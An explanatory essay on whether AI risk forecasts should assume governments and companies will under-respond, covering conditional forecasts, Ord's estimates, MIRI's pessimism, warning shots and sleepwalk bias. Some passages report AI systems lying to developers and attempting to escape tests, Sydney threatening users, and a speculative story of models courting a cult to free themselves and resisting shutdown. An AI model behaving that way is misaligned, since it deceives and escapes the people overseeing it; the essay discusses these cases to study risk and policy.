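# Should forecasts of AI risk assume that society will under-respond?

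## What an AI risk forecast says about society's response

A forecast of AI risk estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a very large harm, from a million deaths to the extinction of humanity. Researchers, policymakers and industry leaders often give their forecast as a single number, known in the field as P(doom), the probability of doom. The number depends partly on how soon very capable systems arrive and how hard they are to control. It also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond once they see the danger coming. Many arguments about AI risk take for granted that they will do too little or act too late, but people disagree about whether forecasters should assume this.

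Take the sentence "AI will by default lead to catastrophe." A person who says it may mean any of three things.

An AI risk forecast may be a **best estimate**, or unconditional forecast. In that case, the forecaster has considered how governments, companies and the public might respond, weighted each possibility by its likelihood, and still expects a catastrophe.

An AI risk forecast may be a **conditional forecast**. The forecaster thinks catastrophe is likely under some assumption, such as no new regulation, but has not said how likely that assumption is to hold.

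A forecast may instead be a **warning**, a statement of what will happen unless someone acts. People usually give warnings in the hope that someone will act, so a warning is not a prediction that nobody will.

The words "by default" fit all three, but how each is judged afterwards differs. If governments act forcefully and no catastrophe follows, a person who gave a warning was not wrong and may even have helped, while a person whose best estimate was a 90% chance of catastrophe has to explain why it was so high. The researcher Stefan Schubert thinks that people switch between predictions and warnings often enough to make their forecasts too pessimistic.

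Climate scientists faced the same problem and adopted separate terms for the two kinds of forecast, which writers on AI risk have not done. The glossary of the IPCC (2018), the United Nations panel on climate change, reserves "prediction" for an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually develop, and uses "projection" for what follows from an assumed path of emissions, which may or may not come about. The panel's baseline scenarios assume no climate policy beyond what governments have already enacted or planned, and the IPCC (2014) describes them as "not intended to be predictions of the future".

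### Response, under-response and planning

A response here means anything governments, companies and the public do to reduce a risk once they have some warning of it, such as a new law or a company's decision to hold back a product. An under-response is one that is too small, too late or too badly aimed to prevent the harm.

Political scientists use a similar term, "underreaction". *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (Maor, 2014) defines it as a systematically slow or insufficient response by policymakers to a growing risk or opportunity, or no response at all. This definition covers the size and timing of a response, but it should also cover the target, because a government can act early, spend heavily and still address the wrong thing. For example, strict rules for public chatbots will do little if the harm comes from a system that a company runs only on its own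 premises.

Whether a response is adequate depends on the danger, so the same law might be enough for a mild danger but an under-response to a severe one. By definition, every catastrophe comes after an under-response. The statement "If AI destroys us, we will have done too little" is therefore true, but it gives no reason to think that we will do too little.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen.

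Worst-case planning, unlike forecasting, means choosing actions to suit a bad scenario whether or not one thinks it likely, usually because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing unnecessarily. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes how officials do this. For each danger, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and rate its likelihood separately. In their scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. They put the chance of this at between 5% and 25% over five years, so they are preparing for something they do not expect, and its failure to happen would not show that their estimate was badly calibrated. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses scenarios of the same kind and calls them "not a prediction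 of what is most likely to happen".

### How the response enters the number

To reach a best estimate, a forecaster first lists the responses that might occur, dividing them up so that exactly one of them will. Each response then needs two numbers: how likely it is, and how likely a catastrophe is if it comes. The forecaster multiplies the two and adds up the results:

P(catastrophe) = sum over responses r of P(r) × P(catastrophe given r)

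Here is an example with three possible responses. The numbers are invented and stand for nobody's view of AI.

| Response | P(r) | P(catastrophe given r) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Partial | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Strong | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **16.4%** |

The best estimate is 16.4%. A forecaster who assumes no response would report 40%, which is correct as a conditional forecast but nearly two and a half times the best estimate. If there were a hundred separate risks with the numbers in this table, a forecaster who gave each a 40% chance would expect forty catastrophes, but only about sixteen would be likely to occur.

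Changing only P(r), with the risk column held fixed, can change the total substantially. A pessimist about politics might give 60% to no response, 30% to a partial one and 10% to a strong one, which raises the total to 28.8%. An optimist who gives them 5%, 35% and 60% gets about 9%. The two agree entirely about the technology and about how much good each response would do, yet the pessimist's total is about three times the optimist's. If they published only their totals, a reader would probably think they disagreed about AI.

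The total is an average of the risk under each level of response, weighted by P(r), so in this example changing P(r) cannot move it below 3% or above 40%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "none" to "strong" lowers the total by 3.7 points. Even with no response, the invented numbers leave a 60% chance that nothing terrible happens, so a forecaster who is certain that society will do nothing still has to answer the technical question.

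The case where no response comes has a probability of only 20%, but it contributes 8.0 of the 16.4 points of total risk, almost half. Someone deciding where to put effort might reasonably spend much of it on that case, while still thinking that some response is four times as likely as none.

The drop from 40% to 3% in the risk column may not measure the benefit of a strong response. Governments are more likely to act strongly once a danger is plain, and a large danger is easier to see than a small one. Strong responses would then occur mostly where the danger was greatest to begin with, and the drop would understate how much they help. It would overstate their benefit if the countries that regulate well are the ones whose companies were already careful. Forecasters can still use the column as it stands, but legislators can't rely on it to estimate what a bill would achieve.

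### Published figures

Few published estimates break the risk down by how society responds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and that each figure depends on the forecaster's own view of several things, including governments' capacity to manage AI. The definition of "doom" also varies, though it usually includes extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that one cannot directly combine estimates that differ in their assumed conditions, time spans or definitions of the outcome. For example, averaging one person's best estimate with another's forecast that assumes no regulation gives a number with no clear meaning.

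Forecasters often don't say which kind of forecast they are giving. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the blog Unfolding Atlas, attributes at least some of the wide spread in AI risk figures to people assuming different responses without saying so. Some expect heavy investment in safety or strict regulation, and others don't. A commenter on the essay suggested reading many apparently unconditional forecasts as forecasts of the "default trajectory". That may well be right, but readers would still have to guess which forecasts to read that way.

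*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, stated the conditions of its forecasts. It used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer over several rounds and can revise their judgments after seeing the group's. The experts rated the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those within their own expertise, and estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, a much lower bar than extinction.

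The experts estimated probabilities under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average probability was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% under pragmatic mitigations. For competition between developers or states, it fell from 16.6% to 7%.

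Both forecasts in each pair are conditional, so a best estimate would require the probability of each scenario and of the responses that fit neither. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else were possible, the estimate for dangerous capabilities would be about 17%. The survey's organisers caution that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

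Readers can easily miss the condition attached to such a number. On the survey's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a headline gives 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years. The words "under current trajectories" appear only in the sentence below. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stay above 10%. Anyone who read just the headline would not know that its figure assumes one possible response by society.

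### Ord's two figures

The philosopher Toby Ord gave both kinds of number separately. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. An existential catastrophe means extinction, an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation or something comparable. The largest single risk was unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, which he put at one in ten.

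Ord explained the total on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). One in six was his best guess and "not a business as usual estimate". If humanity mostly ignored the risks, he would put the figure at about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets. People would probably remove one, and might remove both if they responded well enough. He expected them to react because the power of these technologies would become impossible to ignore as they matured, and because near misses would alert people to the danger.

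Ord's expectation of a response therefore halves the total risk, but the two figures are not enough to determine his P(r). The result would be one in six if society were equally likely to ignore the risks, leaving the total at one in three, or to eliminate them. It would also be one in six if society were certain to make a moderate effort that halved the danger, which is closer to the image of the bullets. Doubling the one in ten for AI would not necessarily give its business-as-usual figure, because the one in three covers every existential risk, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and the response need not reduce each by the same proportion.

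Ord broke the AI figure down differently, into about a 50% chance that someone creates an intelligence greater than humanity's this century and, if so, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Both percentages include society's response, but Ord did not estimate it separately, so a reader who did not know his method could not find it in the figures.

Ord's definition also determines when a response is too late, because it dates an existential catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which can be long before anyone dies. With an asteroid, that moment would be the last day on which a deflection mission or a food stockpiling programme could still have worked. A government that started after that day would have under-responded, however much it spent.

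Ord agreed, when asked, that business as usual meant roughly continuing present efforts rather than making no effort at all. He added that it was hard to define, because it could mean holding fixed either today's level of effort or today's rate of growth in effort. This was part of his reason for making the best estimate his main figure. The baseline also changes over time. Under the IPCC's rule, for instance, a law counts as a response while campaigners are still asking for it, but becomes part of business as usual once a government plans to adopt it. Two no-response forecasts from different years may therefore assume quite different amounts of regulation.

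In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, four years after the book, Ord reported that none of his estimates had moved far, though most were round numbers, so a modest change would not show. He thought the race between large companies had made the AI situation worse, and that governments had made it better by beginning to act. He also separated two ways in which a risk estimate can fall, using climate change as the example. People had lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what business as usual would have produced. Scientists had also narrowed the plausible range for how strongly the climate reacts to carbon dioxide, which made extreme warming look less likely without anyone having acted to prevent it. In the formula, evidence that people are acting changes P(r), while evidence about the climate's sensitivity changes the risk that remains under each response. An estimate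 of AI risk could likewise fall for either reason, but only evidence that people are acting would bear on how society responds.

Views on how much weight to give a poor response from society fall into three groups. Some people predict that governments, companies and the public will probably do too little, and think a best estimate has to reflect that. Others think forecasters tend to underestimate how far people will go to avert a disaster they can see coming. A third group takes no position on the odds but argues that society should prepare for a poor response even if a good one is more likely.

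## The case for expecting an inadequate response

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its essay *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome if they do not. This forecast is conditional, and it becomes a best estimate of what will happen only if one also argues that governments will not step in, or will do so too late. Writers connected with MIRI have supplied much of that argument. They mean it as an accurate description of how people and institutions behave, not just as a cautious planning assumption.

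### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* in 2017. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Many researchers at the time thought AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its dangers. Yudkowsky thought they were waiting for an event that would make it clear to everyone that it was time to start, and he argued that no such event would come.

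He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. The usual explanation is that people glance at each other to see whether there is an emergency while trying to look calm themselves, so everyone sees calm faces.

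A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can leave the building without looking foolish. Yudkowsky concludes that people who hesitate over an uncertain danger are often afraid of embarrassment, even if they think they are waiting for better evidence.

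Yudkowsky doubts there can be an alarm for AGI, a sign nearly everyone would accept that it was close, partly because even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. People outside the leading project know even less, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

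AI researchers also tend to judge how far off advanced AI is by how hard their own work feels. But companies pay them to do what is difficult with current tools, so the work will feel hard until advanced AI arrives. Milestones don't settle the question either, because each can be interpreted in two ways. The computer Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion in 1997 showed some progress in AI, but it also showed that a machine could play chess well without much general intelligence.

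Yudkowsky adds some evidence that confident experts had no real model of the future. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Others were asked the same question about every task, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

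The essay's forecast that disagreement would continue has held up well. Yudkowsky expected sceptics to point out, shortly before AGI, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, but experts still disagree about how near AGI is.

The essay does more to show that people will not agree than to show that their disagreement will prevent an adequate response. Governments often pass laws that many experts and much of the public oppose. They can also prepare for a technology by regulating it without agreeing on when it will arrive, as they do with pandemics. The smoke experiment is a loose comparison because governments employ people whose job is to report signs of danger. Katja Grace and Matthew Barnett, who both write about AI forecasting, have published criticisms of the argument.

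### Institutions that fail at easier tasks

Yudkowsky's essay also has an argument about competence, which he calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects every bank account and credit application with a nine-digit number, stored as plain text. He predicts that the country won't fix this system even after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country capable of responding well to the theft would not have built such a system. In his view, a shock can correct an institution that already does nearly everything right, but it will not turn a badly failing institution into a good one.

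His book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, explains how such failures can last without anyone wanting them. One of its central questions, according to MIRI's *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"*, is why society neglects improvements that look easy. The book gives three main answers. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain nothing from making it well. Sometimes somebody else has good information, but the decision-makers cannot tell it from bad. And sometimes everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium, where all would gain by changing together but anyone who changes alone loses.

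The book's main example is intravenous feeding for infants who cannot digest food. For decades, the standard American mixture used soybean oil as its fat, and many of the infants suffered liver damage. In one trial with infants whose livers were already damaged, 18 of the 49 on soybean oil died or needed a transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 on fish oil. Yet for years it was illegal to sell the fish oil mixture across state lines. No single doctor could change the rules, researchers had little to gain from running a large study to confirm the result, and voters and politicians could not distinguish this warning from hundreds of others.

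All three causes plausibly apply to AI. A minister who restricts it would annoy voters and investors now, while the benefit may come under another government. Most legislators cannot judge a technical dispute between a company and its critics. A company that slows down on its own may lose its customers to a less careful one.

But the same account allows for sudden change. Yudkowsky says politicians avoid subjects that journalists treat as unserious, and journalists treat a subject as unserious because no leading politician will discuss it. Support for a change can therefore grow for years with little visible effect and then break through quickly, as he thinks happened with gay marriage in the United States. If so, a long period of inaction on AI is weaker evidence that inaction will continue than it seems.

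Yudkowsky also warns against applying the idea everywhere. In the chapter *Living in an inadequate world*, he rejects the simpler explanation that the infants died because parents do not care much about their babies, which he calls "false cynicism". If that were true, few parents would make extraordinary efforts to save them, but some drove for hours every month to fetch the better mixture from a hospital in Boston. He says that people who look for incompetence will always find some, so each claim of it needs a prediction that could fail. By this standard, observing that governments often perform badly is not enough to show that they will fail on AI.

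### Whether a warning shot would help

Many people who accept that governments are slow still expect them to act after a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that could alert people to a larger danger. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that governments are often reactive by design and that officials find it hard to justify regulating an abstract risk in advance. After an incident, campaigners can ask them to respond to a failure that has happened instead of one that might. Measures that now look impossible, such as a pause in AI development, might then at least be open to discussion.

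Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued against this in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), citing the response to COVID-19. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and only a few researchers wanted to do the work, often with public money. Yet more than a year later the world was nowhere near a ban, and the US government was still funding the research. Restricting AI would be much harder, because it means opposing enormous commercial interests on the basis of a more abstract argument. Soares concluded that if governments couldn't restrict gain-of-function research after a pandemic, they would probably fail to restrict AI after a warning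 shot.

He said he did not really understand the reply that AI may need only small and imprecise government action. He had more sympathy for the reply that the people giving good advice in 2021 were too junior and might be senior by the time it mattered. But he thought that anyone relying on this should explain why sensible people would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Several commenters thought that he had drawn too much from one case. They pointed to problems that governments had handled seriously, some of them before any disaster:

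- the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates
- the tracking of asteroids
- the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons

One commenter observed that a government can be good at a hard task and bad at an easier one, which weakens any inference from how governments handle viruses to how they will handle AI. Another, who had worked on policy, said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform, which would mean Soares checked too early. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

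The later history of gain-of-function research supports each side in part. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares reported in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the United States seemed inclined to end public funding for it. There was still little or no international coordination. This late and partial response is probably a better guide to what pessimists should expect than the "approximately nothing" of Soares's essay.

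The essayist Gwern raises a more basic objection in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, arguing that people infer that an incident was a warning shot rather than observe it. People call an incident a disaster if it does serious harm, but if it does none, one person sees a narrow escape while another sees a minor bug and some evidence that the danger was exaggerated. People who promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore promising only to do so once something convinces them.

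Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. People found the threats funny because Sydney had no means of carrying them out. Microsoft adjusted the product, and Sydney became a familiar piece of internet culture. Gwern expects AI's early attempts at deception to look similarly clumsy. In the same way, major industrial accidents often come after small, harmless failures that staff have learned to treat as normal.

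This objection is strongest for near misses. Many people also use "warning shot" for an incident that kills thousands, which nobody would dismiss. And some industries have learned to take near misses seriously. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and that banking rules treat them as information about risk. AI has no settled practice of this kind. The same paper cites a finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that regulations and databases disagree on whether a near miss counts as an AI incident.

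### Poor reactions to shocks

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their supplement that clearer warnings may come, but doubt that people will use them well. By 2025, AI systems had already lied to their developers and tried to escape from test environments. They recall people saying in 2010 that such behaviour would surely make the world take notice, but describe the actual reaction as "a collective shrug". The attempts were infrequent and happened in artificial laboratory tests, so each one was easy to explain away.

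*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an incident that should be harder to dismiss, in which developers catch a capable model subverting security measures in a way that only makes sense as an attempt to escape. The post does not claim that developers are likely to catch a model doing this.

A second problem is that people might draw the wrong lesson from a clear disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not act so clumsily that people had time to react. A clear disaster would therefore probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

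The supplement's example of a misdirected reaction is the invasion of Iraq. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States responded by also overthrowing the largely unconnected government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to do so and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares also find some hope in this, since a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if the two had little to do with each other, provided that people in government had prepared for it. In their view, a shock gives power to whoever has a plan ready, which makes the result hard to predict from the shock alone.

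People who expect an inadequate response also doubt that AI companies could learn from a disaster as engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually cannot find the cause inside the model, so it retrains the model until the behaviour is rare. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt a technical fix, but a government can order a company to stop without knowing exactly what went wrong.

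MIRI's researchers treat the question as open. Their 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, proposes historical case studies to find out what makes a warning shot lead to useful change.

### Putting numbers on it

One commenter in the debate estimated how likely warning shots are to make the difference between doom and a flourishing future, assuming that doom would follow without them. The estimate multiplies four rough guesses:

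| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People working on AI safety have a good plan for reacting to it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan changes the outcome | 5% |
| **All four** | **about 0.66%** |

The total is so low mainly because of the last row, not because the commenter was extremely pessimistic about society. The first three steps multiply to about 13%, so the commenter saw roughly a one in eight chance that a warning shot would occur and lead governments or companies to carry out a good plan. The 5% in the last row reflects a belief that AI risk is very hard to reduce even then. The calculation also leaves out anything governments might do without a plan from the AI safety community, so it is not an estimate of P(r), the probability of each response.

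Another commenter put the chance of a warning shot at only 12%. Much of the gap may come from this commenter's definition, which included only sudden events at least a tenth as shocking and deadly as the attacks of 11 September. Assuming a warning shot in 2023 and AGI in 2050, the commenter gave an 85% chance that the warning shot would have no major effect, 12% that it would make things a lot worse and 3% that it would make them a lot better. It could make things worse because strict rules might slow the most careful developers first, and because frightened people often make poor decisions. The commenter called these numbers very unreliable, and they are useful mainly for showing that a pessimist may fear a bad response more than no response.

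### Four mechanisms

The arguments so far rely on four different mechanisms, which have different implications for what society will do.

The first reason to expect an inadequate response is competition. A company that delays a product to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay, but the benefit is small if its rivals carry on. The same is true of a country that restricts its own industry. Each might keep going even if it would prefer that everybody slowed down. This can happen even when everyone understands the danger, so better evidence alone would not prevent it, though an agreement that the parties could verify might.

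Another difficulty is that preventing a catastrophe requires sacrifices now for benefits that come later. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of its author, who knew his diet was unhealthy but changed it only after a bad blood test result. In politics, the benefit is also invisible because nobody can point to a catastrophe that did not happen. According to a commenter on Soares's essay, supporters of pandemic preparedness got $30 billion into a major US spending bill after COVID-19 but lacked the influence to keep it there when other interests competed for the money.

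People may also disagree about what an incident means, as Gwern expects. This disagreement can block a response even if acting would require little sacrifice and no rival would gain from it. Developers have a financial reason to prefer the mildest explanation, and they usually know the most about what happened.

Finally, governments may act forcefully on the wrong problem. They might punish the user who misused a system, or ban one product, while companies go on developing more capable models. Such a response could be inadequate even if it were fast, expensive and popular.

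Each mechanism leads to predictions that people can check:

| Mechanism | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Companies and governments weaken safety measures and give their rivals as the reason | A leading company or country accepts a costly limit and keeps to it while rivals do not |
| Costs now, benefits later | Cheap measures pass, costly ones stall, and budgets shrink once attention fades | Legislators pass costly measures before any great harm and go on funding them |
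| Disagreement about incidents | Estimates of the danger stay as far apart after an incident as before | Investigators agree on a cause and opinions move closer together |
| Action on the wrong problem | New rules deal only with the product or misuse in the latest incident | New rules also cover dangers that no incident has yet shown |

Pessimists could count any government response as support for their view, because inaction fits the first three mechanisms and they can say that extensive action was the wrong action. To avoid this, a forecaster has to say beforehand which measures would be well aimed. The AI incidents of 2026 are an early chance to apply this test.

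The four mechanisms also overlap, so they are not independent chances of failure. For example, a company under pressure from competitors has more reason to call an incident a minor bug, and rivals could reach an agreement more easily if people clearly understood a shared danger. Removing one obstacle may therefore weaken others. The time available to do this depends partly on how long takeoff lasts, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

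### Leaders whose own lives are at stake

The best reply to this case is that it relies on the wrong reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens). With most dangers, politicians could wait for a disaster before acting, because the victims would almost certainly be other people. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including the politicians, and there might be no smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI much as they treat a possible war with a rival power, and would act without waiting for a disaster.

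Nuclear weapons are the main precedent. Governments recognised what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but could not agree on the details. People who expect society to respond adequately also argue that concern about AI has been growing without a catastrophe, and that job losses could create pressure for restrictions too.

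This weakens Soares's argument from gain-of-function research. Few heads of government thought that a laboratory virus was likely to kill them personally, and it's reasonable to expect people to try harder when they are protecting themselves. One of the commenters who disagreed with Soares also listed the chance of personal harm to decision-makers among the factors that determine how governments react.

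However, the reply applies only to leaders who believe that AI could kill them, and the fire alarm argument is largely about whether they will believe it in time. A leader who hears credible experts on both sides may choose the more comfortable view. Vivid events change many people's minds more than abstract predictions do. Realistic scenarios and demonstrations might have some of the same effect without anyone dying, but this is still mostly a hope.

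The nuclear precedent also gives some cause for concern. The United States took the atomic bomb seriously before it existed, and responded by building one as fast as possible. Leaders who think of AI as they think of war may likewise decide that the greatest danger is that a rival will develop it first. Both superpowers said they wanted disarmament but did not disarm, although later agreements reduced the danger and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

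Yudkowsky, quoted by a commenter on Soares's essay, sees further reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. A few powers could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because only some countries could mine uranium and the equipment to enrich it was difficult to build. Nuclear weapons also earned their owners no money, whereas AI becomes more profitable as it becomes more capable, and nobody knows at what point it would become uncontrollable. He concedes that a narrow supply chain for AI chips might make control easier.

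A forecaster who accepts the reply should shift some probability from governments ignoring AI altogether to governments restricting it effectively, especially if rival governments come to see the same danger to themselves. Some probability should also shift to a race between states that take AI very seriously, which might be more dangerous than neglect.

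## The case that this expectation is a bias

People who expect governments and companies to do too little may be making the common mistake of underestimating how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. Stefan Schubert named this tendency sleepwalk bias in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016). His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, and forecasts that the world would run short of resources. Schubert thinks that catastrophe was possible in most of these cases, and that forecasters went wrong by leaving out the effort people would make to prevent it.

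He gives two causes. The first is that extending a graph of AI capability by a few years is easier than predicting how voters, ministers, courts and rival companies will react once they are frightened. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings, so they can mistake a warning for a very pessimistic prediction.

Forecasters who extend a trend come to hold a mistaken belief themselves, but a warning mistaken for a prediction may mislead only its audience. If that confusion explains most of the pessimism, people should discount alarming public statements about AI, but they would have much less reason to doubt a figure like Ord's one in six, which already allows for society's response.

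Schubert calls sleepwalk bias a *pro tanto* reason to worry somewhat less about existential risk, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it and people could still be too optimistic overall. Because the bias is so common, researchers who study existential risk probably share it, but they have also thought about the subject for a long time and may have overcome it or even overcorrected. He adds that nobody should use the idea as an excuse to do less, because a reassuring forecast can discourage the effort needed to make it come true. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which builds on his essay, recommends making more conditional forecasts for a similar reason.

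### Chosen cases

A commenter on Schubert's essay quoted a much stronger claim by Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*. Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters" is that humanity finds a way to avoid any such disaster it can see coming. His examples are famine, nuclear war, the end of oil and US government debt. One clear counterexample would refute this law, whereas Schubert's claim is compatible with any number of disasters, as long as people expected even more.

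Other commenters disputed Adams's examples. Malthus's forecast was conditional, since he thought food would run out if the population grew without limit. The Cold War ended after several near misses when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, which is hard to describe as humanity seeing a disaster coming and avoiding it. The US budget deficit was shrinking when Adams wrote, but the debt was still growing.

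These objections also matter for Schubert's weaker claim. When a predicted disaster does not happen, people may have acted to prevent it, the danger may have been smaller than forecasters thought, or everyone may have been lucky. Only the cases where people acted are evidence of sleepwalk bias.

Another commenter listed disasters that people had expected somebody to prevent, including the First World War, when diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis. Schubert asked whether these were just cases of sleepwalking, or cases in which observers had wrongly predicted that someone would act. The distinction matters because a bias is a gap between what people expect and what happens, so neither a list of disasters nor a list of narrow escapes can show whether the bias exists. At least one of the commenter's examples seems to be the second kind. In the commenter's account of the 2008 financial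 crisis, traders took large risks because they wrongly assumed that the authorities had learned to prevent recessions.

One reader suggested checking how a representative sample of predictions and warnings turned out, but thought this would be hard to do. Most people who issue a warning never say what response they expect, so there is often nothing to compare with the outcome. The sample would also be biased for the worst dangers, because any society that can check its record has survived every threat of extinction so far, however careless it was. A comment on Adams's blog made a similar point and added that people born after a loss tend not to notice it, as with the American chestnut tree.

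Schubert's essay makes sleepwalk bias plausible, mainly because extending a trend is easier than modelling a reaction. It does not measure the bias, so a forecaster who accepts the argument still does not know how much to adjust.

### When people do sleepwalk

After reading the comments, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
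- It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it. He gives the financial crisis as an example, and possibly AGI.
- People can see the danger, but it is not vivid enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. His example is climate change.
- Conflicts are hard to overcome, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
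- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

People who expect an inadequate response to AI believe most or all of these conditions hold. Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument is that the danger will stay unclear, and the argument from competition is that companies and states will not restrain themselves while rivals carry on. MIRI's researchers also think making a superintelligence safe is extremely hard. So someone could agree with Schubert that people usually overestimate sleepwalking and still think AI is an exception.

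Schubert himself suspects that people do not distinguish enough between dangers that society is likely to neglect and those it is not. Suppose society has a 20% chance of neglecting each of eight easy dangers and an 80% chance of neglecting each of two hard ones, an average of 32%. A forecaster who gives all ten a 50% chance of neglect is too pessimistic on average but too optimistic about the two hard ones. If AI is one of those two, lowering the forecast to correct for sleepwalk bias would make it less accurate. Schubert concludes that forecasters should model the likely response to each existential risk separately.

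### A thousand deaths, forgotten in a week

Schubert later took up the same question for AI, after the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a speculative history of the coming decades in which AI capable of transforming the economy arrives in about 2036.

In his story, hackers in the 2030s steal a drug company's AI model and publish it. Unknown people use it to design a pathogen, which they release at Dubai airport. It kills about 1,000 people, then dies out because it kills its hosts faster than it can spread. A slightly different pathogen might have killed two billion. The public condemns the hackers, but no legislature passes a major law, and people forget the incident within a week.

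Stranger incidents follow. A personal assistant model contacts isolated people who live near its data centre, apparently to found a cult that will free it. A medical model hacks a cluster of computer chips and resists shutdown until people physically destroy the facility. Hobbhahn writes that the public forgets such events as quickly as it forgot an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022, because the people who read the news and the incentives are the same as before.

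Schubert replied that an oil spill is a poor comparison, because people understand oil spills and one spill does not usually make them expect many more. He expected people to be far more alarmed by AI incidents, which would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was getting much more powerful every year. In a longer reply, he also argued that Hobbhahn overestimated economic incentives relative to the power of governments, and he was not convinced that governments would target their response as badly as Hobbhahn expected. He noted that public concern and government capability seem fairly independent, and that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about both.

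Schubert has the stronger argument about public alarm. The incidents that people have dismissed so far, such as the chatbot Sydney's threats, did little or no harm, but a thousand deaths from an engineered pathogen would be hard to dismiss.

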